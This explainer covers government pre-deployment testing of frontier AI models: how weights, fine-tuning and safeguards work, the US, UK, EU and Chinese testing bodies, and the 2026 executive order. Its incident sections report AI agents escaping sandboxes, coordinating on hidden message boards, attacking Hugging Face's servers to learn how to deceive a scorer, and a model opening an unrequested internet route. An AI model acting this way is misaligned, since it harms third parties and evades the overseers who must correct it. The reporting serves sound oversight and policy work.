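# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and what happens when model weights get out

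## Frontier models, their weights and the government bodies that test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. The same model that repairs a program for one user may help another break into a computer network or work on a dangerous pathogen. Since late 2023, several governments have assigned public bodies to examine frontier models. Some of this work is pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its developer makes it available to a stated group of users.

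A test protects people only if the developer or a government acts on the result, by strengthening the model's safeguards, limiting who may use it, delaying its release, or withdrawing it later. Most of these measures work only while the developer controls the model, which depends on who holds the files containing its weights.

### What weights are

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple calculations that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. A program splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then combines these lists with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

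Before training, the weights are random and so is the output. During training, the program compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. After enough repetitions, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, programming, chemistry and other subjects. No single weight corresponds to a single fact, which is one reason nobody can simply look up the dangerous information in a model and delete it.

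The code that runs a model is short and mostly public, so the weights are the valuable part. They are also easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The largest models are several times bigger and need racks of specialised processors to run at a useful speed, but copying them takes only storage and a network connection. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and alter the model without repeating a training run that may have cost more than a hundred million dollars.

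### Served models and downloaded models

The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or with the cloud companies that host it. Users send requests through a chat window or from their own software through a programming interface (an API). The model runs on the host's servers, and only the answer comes back. The developer can see the request, decline to serve it, replace the model overnight or close the account.

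An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in this way on 16 June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the American testing body. After the download, the model runs on the user's own machines and no request travels back to Z.ai. The licence that comes with such a model may forbid certain uses, but a licence is a legal text and has no effect on what the files can do. (People often call these models "open source". Strictly, that term would also cover the training code and perhaps the data, which many developers keep to themselves.)

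The distinction between open-weight and closed models is less clear in practice. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter requests and suspend users much as the developer of a closed model does. But a user who dislikes the host's rules can move to another host or download the files. A closed model's weights may also leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, or be stolen.

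### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, which changes its weights. As in the original training, the process shows the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly, and repeats. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because the model already has its general abilities and needs only a small adjustment. A law firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own contracts so that new drafts follow the house style. A common shortcut reduces the cost further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers on top of them.

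Developers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights, so it can inspect the examples and reject some. Even so, Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, treats the launch of such a service as a significant change to a system and a reason to test it again. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without the developer's service or permission.

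Fine-tuning also helps make models safe to sell. A freshly trained model only continues text. Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training on scores that people or other models give to its answers) to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. Because training produces this behavior, more training can change it.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

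A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are in the weights and others are outside them, and only those in the weights are passed on when someone else gets the files.

To build a safeguard into the weights, a developer typically trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing during reinforcement learning. The model learns a tendency to refuse, but the dangerous knowledge usually remains. The tendency can't be switched off separately, because it is stored in the same numbers as everything else in the model. Users have found many ways around such refusals with carefully designed inputs called jailbreaks. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the tendency to refuse, although retraining can remove it.

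The safeguards around the model are separate programs and company procedures. An input filter, often a smaller model trained for the purpose, checks each request and blocks dangerous ones before they reach the main model. An output filter does the same with the answer, sometimes while the main model is still generating it. Account checks restrict sensitive functions to customers whose identity the developer has confirmed. The developer also monitors many conversations for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as a user asking for a dangerous procedure in twenty harmless-looking pieces, and can suspend the user if it finds one.

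Someone who asks a closed model for help with a nerve agent has to get past the account check, the input filter, the model's own refusal and the output filter, and the request leaves a record that an investigator may later read. If the same person uses a downloaded copy, only the model's own refusal stands in the way. When a researcher reports a new jailbreak, the developer of a closed model can adjust the filters for every user at once, but a developer can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded.

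### Who does the testing

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. According to its website, it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, mainly through tests that it designs and runs. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

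The American testing body has had three names. A 2023 executive order under President Biden established it as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration relaunched it in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a statement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, that complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The current name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from the autumn of 2026. It matches an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* describes. Most of the centre's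 published evaluations carry the earlier name, CAISI.

The centre has remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It is the industry's main contact in the government, makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

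ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The centre had no permanent director at the time, and two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had asked its officials to report informally to an office of the White House. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that political appointees could mute unwelcome findings, while others expect closeness to the president to give the centre more influence and perhaps more funds.

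The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but on 24 November the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft covers methods and does not replace reports on how particular systems performed. Congress had begun asking about the absence of those reports in August.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024, inside its directorate-general for digital policy. The office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and may evaluate them itself. This makes it a regulator, unlike the British institute and the American centre.

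China's Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, took roughly its present form in 2014 and shares its staff with the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. Its role in AI grew out of its control of online content. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the agency.

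### The risks they test for

The British and American bodies both prioritize the risks of cyberattack and of biological and chemical weapons. For cyberattack, AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model with software tools must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The Straits Times reported that AI models have already uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, and that governments and companies around the world took websites offline in response on 22 October 2026.

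For biological and chemical weapons, the central concept is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the best alternative, such as an internet search. Measuring uplift is difficult because most of the relevant knowledge also has legitimate uses. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre, covers this dual-use knowledge. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's research lead was more surprised that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

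The remaining concern is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its instructions and people cannot reliably notice, stop or correct it. Since its first year, AISI has tested whether models can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter from the institute in Parliament on 30 November 2026. In the letter, the institute told him that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham responded by offering the institute's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

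The American centre's remit covers "demonstrable risks" and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. In October 2026, however, the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) take actions nobody instructed them to take, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. So the US government also addresses loss of control, at least in advice to developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers all of these risks and harmful manipulation. The Chinese assessments start instead with content that Chinese law forbids, chiefly political content.

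### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Saying that a model "passed" its government test can be misleading, because AISI itself considers the science too young for its evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and because the word "test" covers several different exercises. If a model declines a tester's request for a dangerous synthesis, that is a good sign about its safeguards, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model could have given a correct answer. To find out, testers need a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with its refusals or filters weakened or removed, which NIST says developers frequently supply. Neither exercise shows what the model would do with an ordinary assignment, a set of tools and little supervision. A single set of questions can serve more than one purpose, as DualChem does when it records both how accurate the models are and whether they answer at all,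 but the results need to be interpreted separately.

| Kind of test | Question | What the tester does | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What can the model do? | Sets hard tasks, often to a reduced-safeguard version | The model completes steps of an attack that earlier models could not |
| Safeguard test | What do the protections stop? | Attacks the protected version with jailbreaks and other tricks | The tester finds a dependable way to get dangerous help |
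| Behaviour test | What does the model do unasked? | Gives it an ordinary task with tools and records its actions | The model enters systems that the task gave it no reason to touch |

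## What counts as deployment, and what can go wrong before it

Testers can examine a model's capability, safeguards and behaviour at several points, and the term "pre-deployment" does not specify which. Its meaning depends on whether the model is being deployed to the developer's own employees, a few partner companies, paying customers or anyone who downloads the weights. A test done before public release may come months after the developer's employees started using the model.

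### From checkpoint to published weights

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Evaluators can test a checkpoint much as they would a finished model, and testing this early leaves the most time to react to a worrying result. But later training shapes when the model refuses requests and how it uses tools, so the finished model may refuse more requests or manage harder tasks than the checkpoint did.

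Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, and it often begins long before the public hears of the model. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects examples from the companies' own documents. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it publicly, and Anthropic's staff worked with versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before customers could.

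The internal version of a model can differ considerably from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Companies may also let a model change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A public chatbot can't do any of this on the company's servers, so testing the chatbot reveals little about what the internal version might do there.

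Outside testing usually comes between internal use and release, although these stages often overlap. Government bodies and independent organisations typically get access to a checkpoint through an API. Strictly speaking, this is already a small deployment, since people outside the company can use the model. The testers' findings apply to the checkpoint and safeguards they received, and the developer may change both before launch.

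In a restricted preview, selected customers use the model for real tasks. The developer knows who they are and can watch them closely, so it may decide that weaker safeguards are enough. That reasoning fails when the model is released to the public, because anyone can open an account, including people who want to cause harm and hobbyists who look for jailbreaks. The developer can still withdraw the model. In June 2026, security concerns forced Anthropic to pull its Fable 5 and Mythos models, according to the German broadcaster DW (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

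Publishing the weights removes that option. It also makes much of an earlier safeguard test irrelevant, because the filters around the hosted model don't come with the download.

Some models pass through these steps gradually. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model can move from experiment to daily reliance without a single moment of deployment. They describe a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while adding tools. By March its capabilities may have changed substantially, although no single change looked large enough to justify a new test.

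### Three hard cases

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only. That counts as deployment under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models that define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Yet *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos "unreleased". Both descriptions are defensible, because Anthropic had deployed the model to its partners but not to the public. A test in May would have come before any public release but after the partners had access. Anthropic's staff had access before the partners did, and the company reported that they had used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development.

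A model that writes its developer's code is a harder case, because the definitions conflict. The two state laws don't count internal use as deployment. They do require large developers to assess the risks of using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Under a 2025 federal bill, a developer deploys a system only by giving access to it outside the developer's own custody. The EU's AI Act covers systems put into service for a provider's "own use", which may include internal deployment, but Pistillo considers the question open. Anthropic has used "deploy" in both senses. Its document on Opus 4.6 mentions snapshots that it "deployed" for internal use, while the one on Opus 4.7 describes heavy internal use "before deploying it".

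Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. A common definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that performs privileged tasks for its developer, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Their definition is more useful for deciding what to test. If a developer lets its own copy of a public model alter the next model's training code, that copy can do damage that customers' copies can't, and testing a customer's copy won't reveal this risk.

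In the remaining case, a developer gives weights to approved researchers. The number of users is limited, as in a restricted preview, but the researchers hold the files, so the developer can't watch what they do or take the model back. Approval also controls only the first copy. LLaMA's weights, for example, spread beyond the researchers Meta had licensed to use them. It makes sense to call this a limited release, but a cautious tester would ask the same questions as before full publication, including what the model can do after someone removes its refusals.

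### Harms that need no release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that testing before public release comes too late for some of the most serious harms. METR compares such testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests work because the products are dangerous mainly to the people who use them after the sale, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

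One danger is theft, since a spy or criminal can steal the weights as soon as they exist, even before launch. A developer can end the risks of a public service by closing it, but stopping a training run doesn't protect the weights it has already produced. Another danger is misuse by insiders, who may have access to a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The third is loss of control. An AI agent working inside the company might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines, even during training.

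Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, made a similar case that spring in Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which observes that companies will be the first to use their own most advanced systems and calls for evaluations before internal use begins. Early testing is especially important when a model helps to build its successor. Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned or compromised model in that position could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the next model's training data. The next model would then have an unknown problem before its own tests began.

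The main reply is that public release gives a model many more users and attackers. A company has far fewer employees than a public service has users, and it has hired and identified all of them. Outsiders may make thousands of attempts in the first week after launch to exploit a weakness that no employee would. METR accepts much of this and describes pre-deployment testing as probably necessary, since it can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. METR proposes adding earlier tests, at the latest before widespread internal use, along with better security for the weights and monitoring of internal use.

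The reply is convincing for misuse by outsiders. It is weaker for loss of control, because that risk depends less on how many people have access than on how many agents are running, what permissions they have, and whether anyone is watching them. A single internal experiment can start tens of thousands of agents at once, and one such experiment went wrong in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

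In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, a model must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

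Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Early reports described it as a pre-release model, but OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that only a few staff used it and that the company never intended to release it. A rule requiring testing before release would therefore not have applied to it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale the same month, after the US government had asked for a delay on national security grounds. In the evaluation, it ran with fewer safeguards than the public version. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, estimated that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

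The trouble had begun in training in May, when an agent that couldn't obtain a file it needed left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Others soon used the store as a message board, and some found ways onto the internet. An internal team noticed both by late May. In late June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the company's account as a series of missed warnings.

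OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used unreported software flaws and login credentials left exposed online to run their own code on dozens of the company's servers and copy some private data.

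Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving them. They inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. According to the investigators, the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Hugging Face's own view was that they were looking for answers to the test (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the intrusion couldn't have improved their scores.

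The models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning shows that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One hesitated over attacking a company that had nothing to do with its assignment, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A few refused and left the message board.

Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its evaluation, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. OpenAI concluded that training had rewarded some forms of cheating, that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and that they adopted goals from one another too readily. It also blamed a gap in its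 own protections, since it monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour but had not done so in these evaluations.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Both figures come from OpenAI itself, and it already knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring. METR and Redwood didn't examine the safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope of their six days at the company. If the hundredfold difference is right, a test of the public product could have missed the behaviour almost entirely.

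OpenAI has since isolated the research model's weights and now requires monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. The incident also led to calls for outside assessors to have lasting access to the laboratories, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to allow this.

### Other breaches during tests

OpenAI's case was the largest of several. Just before it became public, the company had disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic has also disclosed containment failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents at both companies in which weak monitoring and containment let AI agents escape their sandboxes and reach outside systems.

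A less alarming episode happened earlier at Anthropic. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did that and then, without being asked, built itself a route to the wider internet. Only the second step counts as unwanted behaviour, because the researcher had asked for the escape.

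It's hard to know how common such incidents are. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but only those that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED found that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The EU's code of practice goes further, calling on signatories to report serious incidents at any point in a model's life, even if they never release the model. In the United States, the public has mostly learned of these breaches because a developer chose to disclose them or, as with Hugging Face, the victim did so first.

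## What authority government testers have

Developers also decide most of what American and British testers get to see. Officials in either country must ask to examine an unreleased model, and the company may refuse. The European Commission can demand access and fine a company that withholds it. In China, a company must go through a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public.

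Besides access, a tester's authority depends on what triggers a test, who runs it, which risks it covers, how long it may last, whether a bad result has consequences, and whether the public hears of it. The American system changed on most of these points during 2026, and in practice it now differs from its written rules.

### The agreements with American developers

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include all frontier developers, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

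Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. The centre, by then called CAISI, had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the administration's priorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the agreements then covered every major American frontier developer. The tests cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities, which matters when a test question would itself reveal something about weapons.

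The agreements don't give the centre a veto. NIST says they support information sharing and "voluntary product improvements". A developer that gets a worrying report can strengthen its filters, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. NIST's announcement doesn't mention a minimum time for a test.

No statute establishes the centre, and bills that would do so had not passed when the new agreements were signed. An administration can therefore rename it or change its priorities without asking Congress, as the Trump administration has done.

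### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The White House then considered a stronger system of review. An early draft of an executive order would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft, which the president declined to sign in May, called for 90 days of government access. The order he signed on 2 June calls for up to 30 days and makes participation voluntary.

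The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government networks. Section 3, on new models, gave three parts of the government 60 days to set up a testing system: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult NIST, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI, the centre that holds the agreements with developers.

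Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The agencies choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

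The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model for biological risks under its own agreements. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the intended scope even more narrowly in a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He wrote that the framework should apply only to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not to each new version of an existing model.

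Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses first. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners.

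Thirty days is the maximum requested under the framework, so a test could be much shorter. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The common shorthand "30 days before release" is therefore wrong on both points. If the order had existed when Anthropic was preparing Mythos Preview, the government's testing period would have ended in early April, before the first companies received the model. The order does not provide for another government test before a public launch, although the CAISI agreements allow later tests.

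Under section 3(c), officials may not use section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give government departments, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the order does not promise that the government will never block a model. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that disagreed with the NSA's designation would need another legal basis to challenge it.

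The order doesn't say what should happen after a bad result. No clause lets the government delay a launch or requires the developer to fix what the testers find. The Congressional Research Service identifies other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

A commentary from NYU's Stern School of Business, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), argues that the order does more than its disclaimer suggests. A mandatory system would need some way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and section 3 tells the government to build one. This is a fair point about cyberattacks, but the order provides no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

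### The framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only companies taking part would see the details. The participants discussed open-source models, and staff from the chip company Nvidia attended, but the sources didn't elaborate.

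The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

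According to the order and officials, the tests measure offensive cyber capability and taking part is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. It also noted that any company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having read the rules.

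The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Published tasks would show attackers what the government considers feasible, and a developer could train a model on them, making the scores meaningless. But these reasons don't apply to the rules on who is covered, how long a review takes, or how a company becomes a trusted partner. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to the secrecy on these points. Smaller developers also have a commercial worry. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

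The secrecy extended to test results. In June, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised. At the time, people inside the White House disagreed over who should review the strongest models and how much the public should see. The centre's silence, which Congress asked about in August, therefore appears to have been deliberate and not just a result of its small staff.

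*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI just because they trust institutions. The rules and results of American testing are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a test was thorough.

### Voluntary on paper

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them out of public use. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company wrote that it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

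*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the centre-left Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a de facto licence. It contends that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat a request as optional. Conner wrote both this article and the list of open questions about the framework, so the two are not independent. The view is not limited to the administration's political opponents, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion from the same two cases by 26 June. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the order for rejecting a licence, but warned on the day it was signed that the review could become gatekeeping.

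OpenAI had called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models on the day Trump signed the order, so it may have been more willing than most to wait, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it gave in to a threat. But Altman's complaint shows that OpenAI would have launched more widely if the government hadn't asked. The delay was short, with 12 days between the limited release and the reported approval. The two cases show that the government can affect a launch without any power under section 3. A developer can't look up in advance what would prompt such a request or what it must do to have it lifted.

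This uncertainty allows favouritism. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the administration could use its choice of trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and the company had sued. The export controls may still have been justified on security grounds, as the Center for American Progress itself acknowledges, but outsiders have no good way to judge because the government kept its reasons secret.

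After the summer's security breaches, the administration turned to self-policing by industry. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining access to systems they were not meant to reach. An internal team at each company will check that these controls work. The companies also agreed to independent audits and oversight by their boards.

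The Accord covers training, which the June order does not, so it is relevant to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where no release was planned. But it gives government testers no role, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply, according to the Associated Press. The Accord's promise of privately hired audits is separate from the promise of government testing, and the two were made by different but overlapping groups of companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May, while Microsoft had such an agreement but did not sign the Accord.

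### Britain's institute and the American request to go first

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to developers' models and has always relied on their consent. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. The institute negotiates with each company over which version it will receive and when, and this determines how long the test lasts. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but it can't forbid a launch.

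Britain has recently published more than the United States. The institute releases its methods, general findings and some results on named models, including joint reports with its American counterpart in late 2024 on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It doesn't publish everything it learns, because developers share unreleased models partly on the expectation that it will protect commercial secrets, and because a full account of a successful attack could help people repeat it.

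Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Debate since then has centered on whether companies should have a legal duty to submit their models for testing. Such a duty would protect the institute if a developer stopped cooperating, and it could guarantee enough time for a proper test. However, most of the companies are American, and Britain is a modest share of their market. Some might respond by launching later in Britain or by sending only what the law required. Developers now help the institute's staff set up tests and explain odd results, and a law can't easily compel that help.

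In September 2026, the press reported that Washington had asked developers to test new models in the United States first. The British arrangement is vulnerable to such a request. If a developer agrees and keeps its planned launch date, the British testers start later and have less time. Britain can object, but it has no legal right to access the model.

The request fits the wording of the June order, which gives the American government access before "other trusted partners". Axios could not establish in August whether a foreign government counts as one. The British government did not respond to its questions, and the European Union declined to comment. The answer matters because an American review under the order covers hacking, while the British institute also examines whether a model could escape human control.

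### The European Union's power to demand a model

The EU's AI Act has a category for models capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may be notified while the model is still in training.

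The developer does most of the testing. It must evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it, with some allowance for delay, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still meet the duties in the Act, but they have to show compliance in another way.

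Article 92 lets the AI Office carry out its own evaluation when the documents a developer has supplied are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after its panel of independent scientists has raised an alert. It can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The request must give reasons and set a deadline.

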